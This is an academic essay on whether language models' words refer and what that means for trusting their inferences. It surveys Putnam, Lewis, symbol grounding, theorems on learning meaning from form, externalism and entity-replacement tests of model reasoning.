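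A structural match is easy to find only if the relations are left open. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (2023) compares language models with brain scans by checking which words are nearest neighbours in each. It answers Newman's objection by specifying the relation that must match, being a nearest neighbour, which is a remedy Newman himself had proposed. Specifying the relation makes a match informative, since most ways of pairing words with patterns of brain activity would not preserve which ones are nearest neighbours.

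In the small world of spaniels and cats, specifying one relation removes all the ambiguity left by permutation. Six interpretations had a spaniel, another dog and a cat. Suppose object 3 is the smallest and object 2 the largest, and the speaker accepts that the cat is smaller than the spaniel and the spaniel is smaller than the other dog. If "smaller than" has its ordinary meaning, only one of the six interpretations fits. But if "smaller than" can also be reinterpreted, all six are possible again, each with some other relation in place of size.

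### Lewis's reply

Putnam thought the second situation was the real one. He argued that any proposal about what fixes reference is "just more theory", because we have to state it in words, and someone can reinterpret those words along with the rest.

Lewis accepts that descriptions alone can't fix what all our words refer to. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, because the words "committed" and "murders" already refer. If someone tried to introduce an entire vocabulary this way, there would be no older words to rely on, and almost any world would supply referents that made the descriptions true. But he thinks Putnam confuses satisfying a constraint on reference with making a description of that constraint true. If size helps to fix reference, the thing we call a cat has to *be* smaller than the thing we call a spaniel, and it isn't enough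 for the sentence "the cat is smaller than the spaniel" to be true on some interpretation of "smaller".

Many philosophers would choose the causal connections between words and things, which the next section discusses, as the constraint that fixes reference. Lewis prefers a constraint on the referents themselves. Some classes of things are more natural than others, in that their members really resemble one another. Silver things are a more natural class than metal things, and both are far more natural than most classes one could make up. On his view, the correct interpretation is the one that best balances making our theory true against choosing natural referents. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils are natural to a lesser degree, because they can be defined from these properties, but only at great length.

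Applied to the small world, this eliminates some of the exchanges. If objects 1 and 2 are dogs and object 3 is a cat, then {1, 2} is a more natural referent for "dog" than {2, 3}, which groups a dog with a cat. That cuts the six interpretations to two. It doesn't settle which of the two dogs "spaniel" refers to, because if the other one is a poodle, poodles are as natural a class as spaniels. Lewis makes a similar concession about Quine's example, where undetached rabbit parts seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all. His reply therefore rules out the cherries but not every rival interpretation. He is sure that some constraint exists mainly because he finds Putnam's conclusion incredible, which gives people assessing a model nothing to check.

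Naturalness does not close the finite-evidence gap. Lewis's principle favours the interpretation on which a dwarf sperm whale is a whale, because the class of all whales is more natural than the class of whales longer than five metres. But a model's answer about the dwarf sperm whale depends on how training shaped the model. If the answer is wrong, the principle justifies calling it a mistake but does not prevent it.

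### Where an exchange does harm

A permutation preserves the truth value of every sentence, including those that nobody has tested yet. Suppose a model's word "whale" referred to cherries, and all its other words had changed their referents to match. The model would still infer "A whale washed ashore" from "A dwarf sperm whale washed ashore." A reader who understood both sentences in the ordinary way would get a true conclusion from a true premise. The change in referents makes no difference to anyone as long as the model only receives and produces words, and the people who write its input and read its output apply those words to things.

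It starts to matter when the system applies words to things itself. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) is about systems in which a neural network recognises concepts in an image and a set of explicit rules draws conclusions from them. One example is a self-driving car with the following rule, which *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) also uses:

pedestrian or red light ⇒ stop.

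A network that systematically mistakes pedestrians for red lights, and red lights for pedestrians, stops in all the right places. Its driving decisions are as accurate as those of a network that gets both concepts right, so training on those decisions doesn't favor the correct concepts. More data doesn't help, even if the training images include every possible combination of lights and pedestrians, because the driving rule treats the two concepts alike, requiring a stop for either one.

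Problems arise when someone reuses the concepts for another task. An ambulance with the same network, but with a rule to stop for pedestrians and drive through red lights, would stop at red lights and drive at pedestrians. Its reasoning would be valid, because "go" does follow from the new rule when the only thing ahead is a red light. The error would be that it had labeled a pedestrian as a red light.

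(The exchange here is less sweeping than Putnam's, since "stop" keeps its meaning. But the old rule can't detect it, for the same reason that the three statements couldn't detect the exchange of objects 1 and 3.)

### Questions up to n

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) proved theorems about the finite-evidence gap in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*. They started from a dispute about computer code. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller had argued that a system trained only on the text of programs could not learn what the programs do. Others replied that programmers write tests into their code, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3". Since programmers usually write assertions that will pass, the text contains clues about which expressions have the same value.

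To find the limit of what such clues could teach, the researchers imagined a learner with an *assertion oracle*. The learner can pick any two expressions e and e′ and any context κ (the text around them), and the oracle always answers correctly:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if e and e′ have the same value in κ, and 0 otherwise.

No real corpus provides as much information as this oracle. The learner has to turn each expression into a representation after asking the oracle a finite number of questions. A second program, which can't consult the oracle, then receives two representations and a context and decides whether the two expressions have the same value there. The learner *emulates* a class of languages if this procedure is correct for every language in the class, every context, and every pair of expressions that can occur in that context.

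The first theorem shows that the learner can succeed in languages where an expression has the same value wherever it can occur, as 2+6 is always 8 in simple arithmetic. To represent an expression, the learner can go through all possible strings of symbols in a fixed order, ask the oracle whether each one equals the expression, and use the position of the first match. The search always ends because the list eventually reaches the expression itself. Two expressions get the same representation exactly when they have the same value. The researchers extend the result from equality to other relations between meanings, including entailment.

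Suppose the list starts with the empty string, at position 0, followed by the digits in order. Then "8" is at position 9, and the learner represents both 2+6 and 4+4 by the number 9. This counts as complete success because the theorem requires only that two expressions share a representation exactly when they have the same value, and consistently replacing each number with a different one preserves this. The definition of emulation therefore sets aside the permutation gap and isolates the question of evidence.

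In the second theorem, an expression's value can depend on its context, as with a variable in a program or a pronoun in English. Each language in the class has a hidden value M, which is a whole number or infinity. Its programs define a function, leq(), that tests whether a number n written in the program is less than M. The learner has to work out in which programs leq() has the same value as True.

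If M is infinite, n is always less than M, so the oracle answers "same" every time. The learner has to stop asking at some point, say after 1,000. But a language in which M is 1,001 would have given the same answers up to then.

| n | M is infinite | M is 1,001 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 | same | same |
| 1,001 and above | same | different |

Since the answers were the same, the learner produces the same representations for both languages. The second program therefore gives the same output on n = 1,001 for both, and is wrong for one of them. Asking more questions doesn't help, because whatever the largest number the learner asks about, there is another language that first differs at the next number. A cleverer learner would fail too, because the argument doesn't depend on how the learner chooses its questions or builds its representations.

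### What the theorem does not say about errors

Under Merrill and colleagues' definition, a single wrong verdict in any context counts as failure. They acknowledge that the definition "permits no performance errors" and suggest a more tolerant version as future work. The theorem therefore leaves open how often a learner would be wrong.

Errors caused by finite evidence could be very rare. Cheng and Cotterell cite evidence that people mention whole numbers with a frequency proportional to the inverse square of the number. On that pattern, only about 6 mentions in 10,000 would be of numbers above 1,000. A learner that tried every number up to 1,000 and then assumed there was no limit would be wrong at most 0.06% of the time, even if the true limit was 1,001. But if the distribution shifted, as it would in a company's accounts, where numbers above 1,000 are common, the same learner could be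 wrong most of the time.

A known upper limit on n removes the impossibility. The learner can find M by repeatedly asking about the middle number in the remaining range and discarding the half that the answer excludes. For numbers up to a million, this takes about 20 questions. Knowing M in advance also removes the impossibility, and the researchers compare M to a cryptographic key.

Moore cites this work for the overly broad claim that "there aren't enough examples to learn meaning from form" in languages of assertions. If expressions keep the same value in every context, finitely many questions are enough for each expression. The impossibility holds only for particular classes of languages where values vary. The paper doesn't prove anything about English, but it predicts a similar result for natural language and sketches a version in which "it" refers back to an unstated number, as in "There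 is a number. Five is less than it."

The theorem is also about what the learner can't know, while Moore is concerned with what the assessors can't know. But the proof works just as well if the hidden value is inside the model and the assessors ask the questions. If the model treats leq() and True alike for every number up to 1,000, the assessors still can't rule out that it starts treating them differently at 1,001. When people assess other people, shared inductive biases make such a switch unlikely.

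### How much the words leave open

The 2021 theorem gives no limit on accuracy. Cheng and Cotterell (August 2026) give one for a different task, by asking how often anyone could recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. The limit depends on H(M | U), the uncertainty about the meaning that remains when only the words are known, including any that the context would have removed.

If there are k possible meanings, and p is the share of utterances that the best possible system gets right, then

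p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − h(p)) / log₂(k − 1).

Here h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures the uncertainty about whether the system's guess is right. The formula is a form of Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory. Since p is on both sides, one has to solve for it numerically.

With four possible meanings and one bit of remaining uncertainty (the uncertainty of a fair coin toss), accuracy can't exceed about 81%. At p = 0.81, h(p) is about 0.70 and log₂ 3 is about 1.58, so the right-hand side is 1 − 0.30/1.58, or about 0.81. A system can reach this limit only if one meaning has a probability of about 81% and the other three are equally likely. If two meanings are equally likely and the other two are impossible, the uncertainty is also one bit, but the best system is right only half the time. The highest achievable accuracy may therefore be far below the limit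 the formula gives.

Cheng and Cotterell first checked the bound on artificial languages with ten meanings and ten contexts. Some utterances always meant the same thing, while others were useless without the context. The eleventh utterance, for example, meant 3 in context 2 and 4 in context 3. As the share of utterances with a fixed meaning grew, both the bound and a trained network's accuracy rose, and the accuracy stayed below the bound. Context works as a key here, much as M does in the 2021 theorem. But questions about larger and larger numbers at least narrow down M, whereas no number of utterances narrows down the context of the next one.

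In the test with Mandarin subtitles, the crude rule scored 85% and the ceiling was 93% or 94% (the paper gives both figures). These scores make the dropped pronouns look easier to recover than they were, because a system can copy the pronoun from the 80% of lines that contain it. If the crude rule got all of those lines right, it recovered only about a quarter of the dropped pronouns, while the ceiling corresponds to roughly two thirds.

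Cheng and Cotterell appear to have calculated the 93% ceiling from 13 possible forms, one for each of 12 pronouns and one for a dropped pronoun, and not from whole sentences. If so, the ceiling applies only to someone who knows nothing about the line except which pronoun it contains, if any. The rest of the line often has clues. For example, someone who asks "have chewing gum?" is probably not asking about themselves. A system that used such clues well could in principle exceed 93%, so the failure of the six tested models to do so is stronger evidence of a limit in the models than of a limit in Mandarin.

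The other experiment used 38,975 rounds of a game in which a speaker and a listener see the same three colour chips. The speaker describes one of them, for instance as "darkish red", and the listener has to pick it out. Cheng and Cotterell kept only the rounds in which the listener succeeded. They then gave the models the description without the chips and tried to recover the colour from the models' internal activity. A guess counted as correct if it fell within 0.2 of the right colour in a colour space whose three axes each run from 0 to 1. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was 70%, and all six models stayed below it.

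Part of the difference between people and models comes from the task, because the listeners chose among three chips while the models had to locate a colour anywhere on the map. The 70% is also an estimate, because descriptions vary too much to count how often each one goes with each colour. Cheng and Cotterell instead measured the remaining uncertainty with a classifier trained on the models' activity. A better classifier might give a lower figure for that uncertainty, which would raise the ceiling.

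The models had between 2 and 14 billion parameters, which is small for late 2026, and Cheng and Cotterell think larger ones might get closer to the ceilings. The theorem applies to models of any size, but only when the input is an utterance without its context.

### What the assessors need to know

Step 4 of the reconstruction of Moore's argument was that the remaining candidates for what a representation stands for can differ on untested cases. The finite-evidence gap supports this step, but the permutation gap does not, because interpretations that differ only by an exchange agree on every possible case. "All whales" and "all whales longer than five metres" disagree about dwarf sperm whales, so they do not differ only by an exchange. The first corresponds to M being infinite and the second to M being 1,001.

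Missing context can also lead a model to a wrong conclusion, and assessors wouldn't prevent that by knowing what its representations refer to. Even if they established that some pattern stands for whoever "she" refers to in a sentence, the model still couldn't identify that person from the sentence alone.

This makes Moore's requirement weaker than it sounds, at least for a model that only reads and writes text. The assessors would have to know how the model's groupings relate to one another on cases they haven't tried, but not that its representation of "whale" stands for whales rather than cherries. They would need to know both for a model that drives a car.

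The 2021 construction also shows why Moore looks inside the model for this assurance. No finite list of questions can establish that M is infinite, but anyone who read the line of the program that defines M would know at once. Nobody writes such a line in a language model, however, and nothing ensures that training stores the boundary of "whale" in one place where an assessor could read it.

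## Could a model's words refer to things anyway?

Correct inferences can't determine what words refer to, because the inferences stay correct when the referents are swapped. If a model's words refer, something else has to connect them to things. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, counts 16 logically possible positions on whether language models have meanings, and has seen people argue for only five. The positions differ over whether training on human feedback matters, whether meaning consists in inference or reference, and whether reference comes from causes inside or outside the model. A position could be right about reference and still give us no reason to trust the model's next inference.

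### The octopus

Much of the debate responds to a thought experiment that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. Two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus that knows no English taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers one of the speakers in the other's place. It may reply sensibly to a message about coconuts, but it can't connect the signal for "coconut" with coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

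As Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Bender and Koller also expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked something like how to build a coconut catapult, because it had never perceived the objects involved. Language models are roughly in the octopus's position, and they often give plausible answers to such questions. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore allow that a castaway might never notice that the octopus had replaced the other. The octopus's messages still seem meaningless, but if they would be meaningless even when every reply was right, their meaninglessness is no reason to expect wrong replies.

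One objection to the intuition itself is that people also talk about things they have never encountered. Few of us have been near enriched uranium, but we can still refer to it.

### Meaning as a role in reasoning

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that models could have meanings without reference. They rely on *conceptual-role semantics*, the view that a word's meaning is the role that the associated concept plays in someone's reasoning. The easiest example is "and". Someone who infers "A and B" from A and B separately, and infers either one from "A and B", means *and* by "and", and doesn't also need to have encountered some object in the world. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to one another to find out what it means, because we can't determine this from its design and training data.

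The view also suits many nonlogical words. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, think that words like "democracy", "love" and "mathematics" would trace back to concepts rather than to things or events in the world.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, object that the rules for "and" describe a pattern that isn't specific to language. An electronic AND gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and the 1s can stand for a high voltage or a bright lamp. Following the pattern therefore amounts to meaning *and* only if the things joined are statements. This seems right, but it counts against models only if their outputs never express statements, which is the point in dispute.

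If conceptual-role semantics is correct, meaning something by a word partly consists in inferring correctly with it, so a model can't do one without largely doing the other. This seems to be the link to reliability that Moore wanted, but assessors couldn't use it as evidence. They would have to know that the model infers correctly, including in cases they haven't tested, before they could say that it means *whale* by "whale". On this view, a model that denies that dwarf sperm whales are whales would have a slightly different concept and might reason perfectly well with it, but the user would still get a wrong answer.

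### Luke and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, accept that a model has no experience of apples or whales, but deny that reference requires such experience. In their example, ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false, because Kurt Gödel proved this.

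Suppose that Luke had never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. The only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. If Luke's beliefs determined whom he was referring to, his message would be about Gödel and would be true. But the message is false, so "Peano" must refer to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen explain this by the history of the name. Luke got it from people who had got it from others, in a chain that leads back to Peano. This view of reference is called *externalism*, and its best-known defenders are Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam.

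Putnam's Twin Earth example counts against explaining reference by a word's role in reasoning. He imagined a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers is made of something other than H₂O, which he called XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets drew the same inferences with the word "water", but the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

Suppose a model trains on the article that Luke read and produces the same false sentence. People had already used the words in its training text to refer to things, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this history may be enough for the model's "Peano" to refer to Peano. They leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community in the right way, but to make the idea plausible they imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the outside world only through text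 on a screen. If Izzy learned to write messages like "Get me out of here!", most of us would presumably accept that he could refer to Peano too.

Luke's message shows that someone can refer successfully and still be wrong. The argument depends on his being wrong, because that is how we can tell whom he is talking about. He can also reason validly from his mistake to another false belief. If he knows that Peano was Italian, he can infer that an Italian proved that arithmetic is incomplete, which is false even though all his words refer.

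Luke is wrong about a fact, but someone whose words refer can also be wrong about what follows from what, which is what an inference task tests. Putnam pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech, though "beech" still refers to beeches when they say it, partly because they leave the distinction to experts. Suppose one of them thinks that "elm" and "beech" are two names for the same kind of tree. This person will infer "there is an elm in the garden" from "there is a beech in the garden", which is a mistake about entailment even though both words refer.

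There is a more general reason why inherited reference can't make a model reliable. Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained on ant trails that accidentally spell out English sentences. If the trails matched an ordinary model's training text letter for letter, identical training would give both models the same parameters, and so the same answers. If externalism is right, only the ordinary model's words refer. Since this doesn't change its answers, it can't make them more reliable. Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a similar case, in which a community's language has the same sentences as English but with quite different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would plausibly end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours.

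The history of a text helps explain why models are often right. People who study whales mostly write true things about them, and a model can learn from what they write. But the text helps because it is accurate, whereas the chain that connects Luke to Peano works just as well even though it runs through an inaccurate article.

Externalism also makes knowledge of reference too easy to be what Moore is asking for. If "whale" in a model's output refers to whatever English speakers use it to refer to, the assessors already know that it refers to whales, but they still don't know whether the model will treat a dwarf sperm whale as a whale.

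### Replies to externalism

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) argues that a word's history can't fix its reference on its own. The history of "water" can explain why the word refers to H₂O and not to XYZ, since there is no XYZ in its history on Earth. But it can't explain why the word doesn't refer to oxygen, since every event in that history that involved H₂O also involved oxygen.

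Deferring to chemists doesn't by itself settle what "water" refers to, because their standards for using the word vary. They use it for pure samples of H₂O and not for pure samples of oxygen, but they also ask for "water" when they want a warm bath for a reaction, and they apply a stricter standard when an experiment is sensitive to isotopes. An externalist would have to explain how the rest of us defer to the right uses without relying on anyone's beliefs or abilities.

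Ostertag adds that, according to Kripke, reference requires an intention as well as a causal chain. Someone who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to your pet aardvark, you are no longer using it to refer to the emperor. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but doubts that either is true.

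The oxygen problem has the same form as the problem with inferences, where several candidates for "whale" fitted the evidence. But the two kinds of evidence exclude different candidates. Inferences made before the discovery of chemistry couldn't distinguish H₂O from XYZ. They can exclude oxygen, because a speaker who accepts that water puts out fires isn't using "water" to refer to oxygen (assuming that "fire" and "puts out" have their ordinary meanings). An externalist could use inferences to fill part of the gap that Ostertag found. This would give a better theory of what "water" refers to, but speakers could refer to water and still make mistakes about it.

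Baggio and Murphy think that externalism works at most for names and for words like "water". It's unclear what place a chatbot's "here" could refer to, or which people its "us" includes. They also follow the philosopher Peter Strawson in holding that people, rather than words, refer to things. But they don't want the truth of a model's sentences to depend on who is reading. If a model writes "Peano taught in Bologna", for example, we should be able to say that the sentence is false, as it is.

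They suggest replacing reference with *aboutness*. A model's summary of research on electrons is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it, even if the model can't refer to electrons. Aboutness is enough for counting errors, so we can measure how reliable a model is without deciding whether it refers. But aboutness gives us no reason to expect few errors, since a false sentence can also be about electrons.

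### Meaningless output that is still useful

Hattiangadi and Schoubye take the most negative position, arguing that what a model writes has no meaning of its own. Their first premise is that words have a meaning on a given occasion only through a speaker's intentions. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they naturally take "bat" to mean the sports equipment, which would make the sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most of us to judge that Sita has nevertheless said something false. If so, her intention made "bat" mean the animal.

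Their second premise is that models can't have such intentions. They argue that training only teaches a model to predict tokens, and that the model encodes "bat" with the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. But the numbers are the same only in the first stage of the computation. Later stages adjust them to fit the surrounding words. Mandelkern and Linzen cite research in which BERT's representations of an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its senses.

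A model can distinguish the two kinds of bat without intending to talk about either. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye don't require intentions to be conscious plans. On their account, an implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to what the speaker then says. General facts about training can't settle whether a model has anything like this, which is partly a question for experiments.

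Hattiangadi and Schoubye also explain why people can gain knowledge from meaningless text. If you ask a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs that bats can, you will naturally take "bat" to mean the animal, since the sentence would otherwise be irrelevant and obviously false. In effect, you pretend that a competent speaker wrote it. They call the result *ersatz* meaning.

So even if they are right, a model can be reliable, in the sense that its sentences usually come out true on the interpretation readers naturally give them. This is the opposite of Luke's case, in which words refer without being reliable. It weakens any argument that a model will make errors because its words don't refer, including Bender and Koller's argument about the coconut catapult.

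### Names that nobody has used before

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald defend a position between inheritance and meaninglessness by comparing models to photocopiers. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what the original means, even though the copier intends nothing. A model writes new sentences, but these too might derive their meaning from the human text it learned from. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copy keeps its meaning only if the copying preserves it, and that someone who copied the book by hand carelessly enough would lose Carson's meaning.

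Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise the harder problem of newly coined names. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot why a program keeps running out of memory. The chatbot blames a single fault, calls it "the Tuesday leak", and both go on using the name. No one had used the name before, so the chatbot can't have inherited its reference. Lederman and Mahowald point out that such cases would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and intentions of their own.

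Another, less demanding explanation is that the name could get its referent from a description in older words, as "Jack the Ripper" did. "The Tuesday leak" would then refer to whatever single fault is using up the memory, but only if the chatbot is right that there is a single fault. If two unrelated faults are using up the memory, the name refers to nothing. The programmer might then repair one of them, conclude that the Tuesday leak is gone and expect the program to stop crashing. So with coined names, unlike inherited ones, a failure of reference can lead directly to a bad inference. But knowing that the name does refer would tell the programmer only that there is exactly one fault, and the chatbot could still be wrong about its cause.

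### What training selects for

Moore's question is about representations inside the model, and so is the account by Coelho Mollo and Millière. They distinguish five things that people call grounding and argue that only one, a representation's connection to what it is about, can solve the problem. Cojocariu (2026) agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* but argues that the problem remains unsolved.

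Drawing on theories of how brain states represent things, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. It must also have the function of carrying that information, which it gets from a history of selection. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept earlier animals with hearts alive. The second condition is needed because a representation must be able to be wrong. The neurons that detect edges in our visual system also respond to some optical illusions where there is no edge, and we can call this a mistake only because their function is to detect edges.

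A language model can meet the first condition indirectly, since its training text comes from people who deal with the world. For the second, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on *fine-tuning*, further training in which developers adjust a model towards answers that are accurate, among other things. Internal states that help to produce accurate answers survive this process because of the information they carry. They think, more tentatively, that learning to predict text may be enough in narrow domains such as board games, where tracking the pieces' positions helps to predict the next move.

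It's hard to say exactly what fine-tuning selects for. Williams discusses the example of a frog that snaps at little black flying things. The habit persisted because these things were mostly flies, so the frog's task is to catch flies, and it fails when it catches something else. In fine-tuning, the feedback often comes from human raters, or from a second model trained to predict their ratings. The states that survive could therefore have the function of tracking the facts or of tracking what raters believe. When the raters are right, their beliefs match the facts, so training on those cases can't favour one function over the other. In a later summary of their argument, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model's representations might be partly or wholly "alien", and not match human concepts.

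*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding gains us if it isn't evidence of understanding. For an assessor, it would be evidence of some past reliability, because a state that has the function of tracking whales must have tracked them well enough during training to be worth keeping. But this evidence has the same limits as a test score, since it only covers past success.

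A representation can refer to something even if it has a poor record of accuracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that an animal may benefit from a predator detector that errs on the side of caution. Suppose that missing a predator is 100 times as harmful to the animal as running away for nothing. Running is then the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1 in 101. Selection could therefore favour an alarm that responds to signs that indicate a predator only 2% of the time. Such an alarm represents predators and works well, even though 98 out of 100 alarms are false.

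### Maps and capital cities

Another proposal is that a model's internal states represent things by being arranged in the same way as those things. Rats have neurons that respond to particular places, and those for neighbouring places tend to be active together. According to several theories, rats use this arrangement as a map when they plan a route. Hattiangadi and Schoubye report that Søgaard had earlier argued that language models represent meanings, because the arrangement of their internal states closely matches that of perceptual and physical spaces.

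Williams, who requires that a system use such a match to succeed at some task, raises a difficulty specific to models trained on text. Human writing reflects how the world is arranged, so a model might have learned the structure of the writing and match the world only as a side effect. The two structures differ where people often mention a country together with a city that isn't its capital, as with Australia and Sydney or Nigeria and Lagos.

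Which structure counts depends on the task. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard yet and keep writing "Warsaw". A model that continues "the capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw" correctly predicts what people write but gets the capital wrong. According to Williams, training determines the model's task, so the model has succeeded if it was trained only to predict text, but failed if developers also fine-tuned it to give true answers.

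Even if the fine-tuned model represents capitals and doesn't just reproduce patterns in text, it will still output "Warsaw". In that case, like Luke, it refers to the right thing but is wrong about it.

An accurate map, unlike an inherited word, lets its user get untried routes right as well as familiar ones. But that benefit comes from the map's accuracy, and an inaccurate map can still be a map of the place. The taxi model's map had impossible streets but was still a map of Manhattan. To rely on a model's internal map, assessors would have to know how accurate it is in the parts they haven't tested.

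### Reference as a matter of degree

Williams, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, asks what connects a representation to a thing. Rhee accepts that this connection matters, but adds that profiles can be rich or thin and that different speakers can form them in different ways. Students in a physics lecture may follow the same explanation by picturing a diagram, working through the algebra or remembering an experiment, and still end up talking about the same quantities. People build their profiles from perception, memory and feeling as well as from language, while a model has only the traces that these leave in text. Rhee concludes that any reference a model has would be derivative and unlike ours, but that this is no reason to deny that its words refer.

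The proposal explains a difference that externalism leaves out. Luke and a historian of mathematics both refer to Peano, but the historian can also tell Peano apart from Gödel, correct mistakes about him and answer new questions. Rhee's account doesn't make clear what a profile converges on when its parts conflict. Luke's only description of Peano fits Gödel. If he still refers to Peano, the history of the name must be what determines this, and the profile only determines how much he can do with the name.

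Reliability depends mainly on what a speaker can do with a word. A speaker's profile of something consists partly of the inferences and corrections the speaker is ready to make about it, so a model with a richer profile will get more questions right. But a rich profile doesn't guarantee reliability, because one built from thousands of texts about large whales could still lead to wrong answers about the much smaller dwarf sperm whale.

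But it does suggest where to look for errors. Rhee argues that even a simple fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, must appear many times and in varied contexts before training makes it a stable part of the model. Things that people rarely write about should therefore have thin profiles. If a model's inferences depend on these profiles, it may solve a problem about Paris but fail the same problem about an obscure village, even though changing the name doesn't change which conclusions logically follow.

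## Do models draw the same inferences when the names change?

An inference that depends only on the structure of the sentences should still hold after a consistent change of names. In a test called *entity replacement*, researchers change the names or numbers in a problem, keep its logical structure, and check whether a model still gets it right.

Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, define the ideal exactly. Some symbols, such as the variables in a formula, are interchangeable, while others, such as "and" and "not", have fixed meanings. A renaming f swaps interchangeable symbols and leaves the rest alone. A model M is invariant if, for every input s and every renaming f,

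M(f(s)) = f(M(s)).

Renaming a problem and then solving it should give the same result as solving it and then renaming the answer. To measure how consistently a model does this, one can rename a problem in several ways, undo the renaming in each answer, and count the different answers that remain. If ten versions produce three different answers, the model scores 1 − (3 − 1)/(10 − 1), or about 0.78. It scores 1 if all ten answers agree, even if they are wrong.

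Ordinary language models can't guarantee that their inferences stay the same when symbols are renamed, because they store a separate list of numbers for each token and training adjusts each list differently. Işık and Li built a network that guarantees this by running one parallel copy of the computation for each interchangeable symbol. In each copy, that symbol gets a special marker and the others all get the same placeholder. The copies share their weights, and the network combines them by averaging. Renaming only changes which copy belongs to which symbol, and an average doesn't depend on order, so the answer is the same apart from the new names.

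This is a guarantee about untested cases, and people can rely on it without knowing what the symbols refer to. But it only guarantees consistency, and someone has to decide beforehand which symbols are interchangeable. That is easy in logic but harder in English. "India" can be replaced with any other name in the step from "India exports tons of rice" to "India exports rice", but not in the step to "a country exports rice", which depends on India being a country. Renaming also doesn't help with the dwarf sperm whale, because replacing "whale" and "dwarf sperm whale" with invented words would remove the information that the question is about.

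### True conclusions from irrelevant premises

In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, which are now old models. They used pairs of sentences in which the answer depends only on the verb phrases, as in the example about India and rice.

In one experiment they kept the names and replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one. "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. They also asked each model separately whether the conclusion was true, false or unknown, and called it *attested* if the model answered "true". A model that draws its conclusions from the premise should reject the entailment either way. Instead, LLaMA was 1.9 times as likely to affirm a false entailment when the conclusion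 was attested, GPT-3.5 2.2 times and PaLM 2.0 times. (In a hand check, 9.6% of the new pairs turned out to be real entailments by accident, so a few of these answers were right.)

The other experiment kept the verb phrases and changed the names. Each figure below is the percentage of true entailments that the model affirmed.

| Names in the pair | LLaMA-65B | GPT-3.5 | PaLM-540B |
|---|---|---|---|
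| original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| labels such as "location X" | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| random rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| random common names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

The models predicted entailment less often after every change, but the share of those predictions that were correct moved by no more than about seven percentage points. Instructing them to ignore prior knowledge made little difference.

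Surprisingly, common names lowered performance more than rare ones did. If the problem were a lack of information about the things named, the obscure village should have been harder than Paris. McKenna and colleagues conclude that names work like an index to memorised text, and that the more text about something a model was trained on, the worse it is at new inferences about it. One of their altered sentences has Helsinki exporting tons of Granny Smith apples. A model has been trained on enough text about Helsinki to rate this as unlikely, but it may have no information either way about Sloterdijk and oatmeal cookies. Models may therefore have done better on the original pairs more because the facts were familiar than because the names were.

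Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, found an even stronger pattern in GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. They divided 1,784 pairs according to whether the correct label agreed with the model's rating of the conclusion as true or false. The two disagree, for example, on "If lions are fed on hay, then lions eat hay", which is valid although lions don't eat hay. On a scale where 0 is no better than always answering "entailment" and 100 is perfect, both models scored 81 or 82 when the label and the rating agreed and almost exactly 0 when they disagreed.

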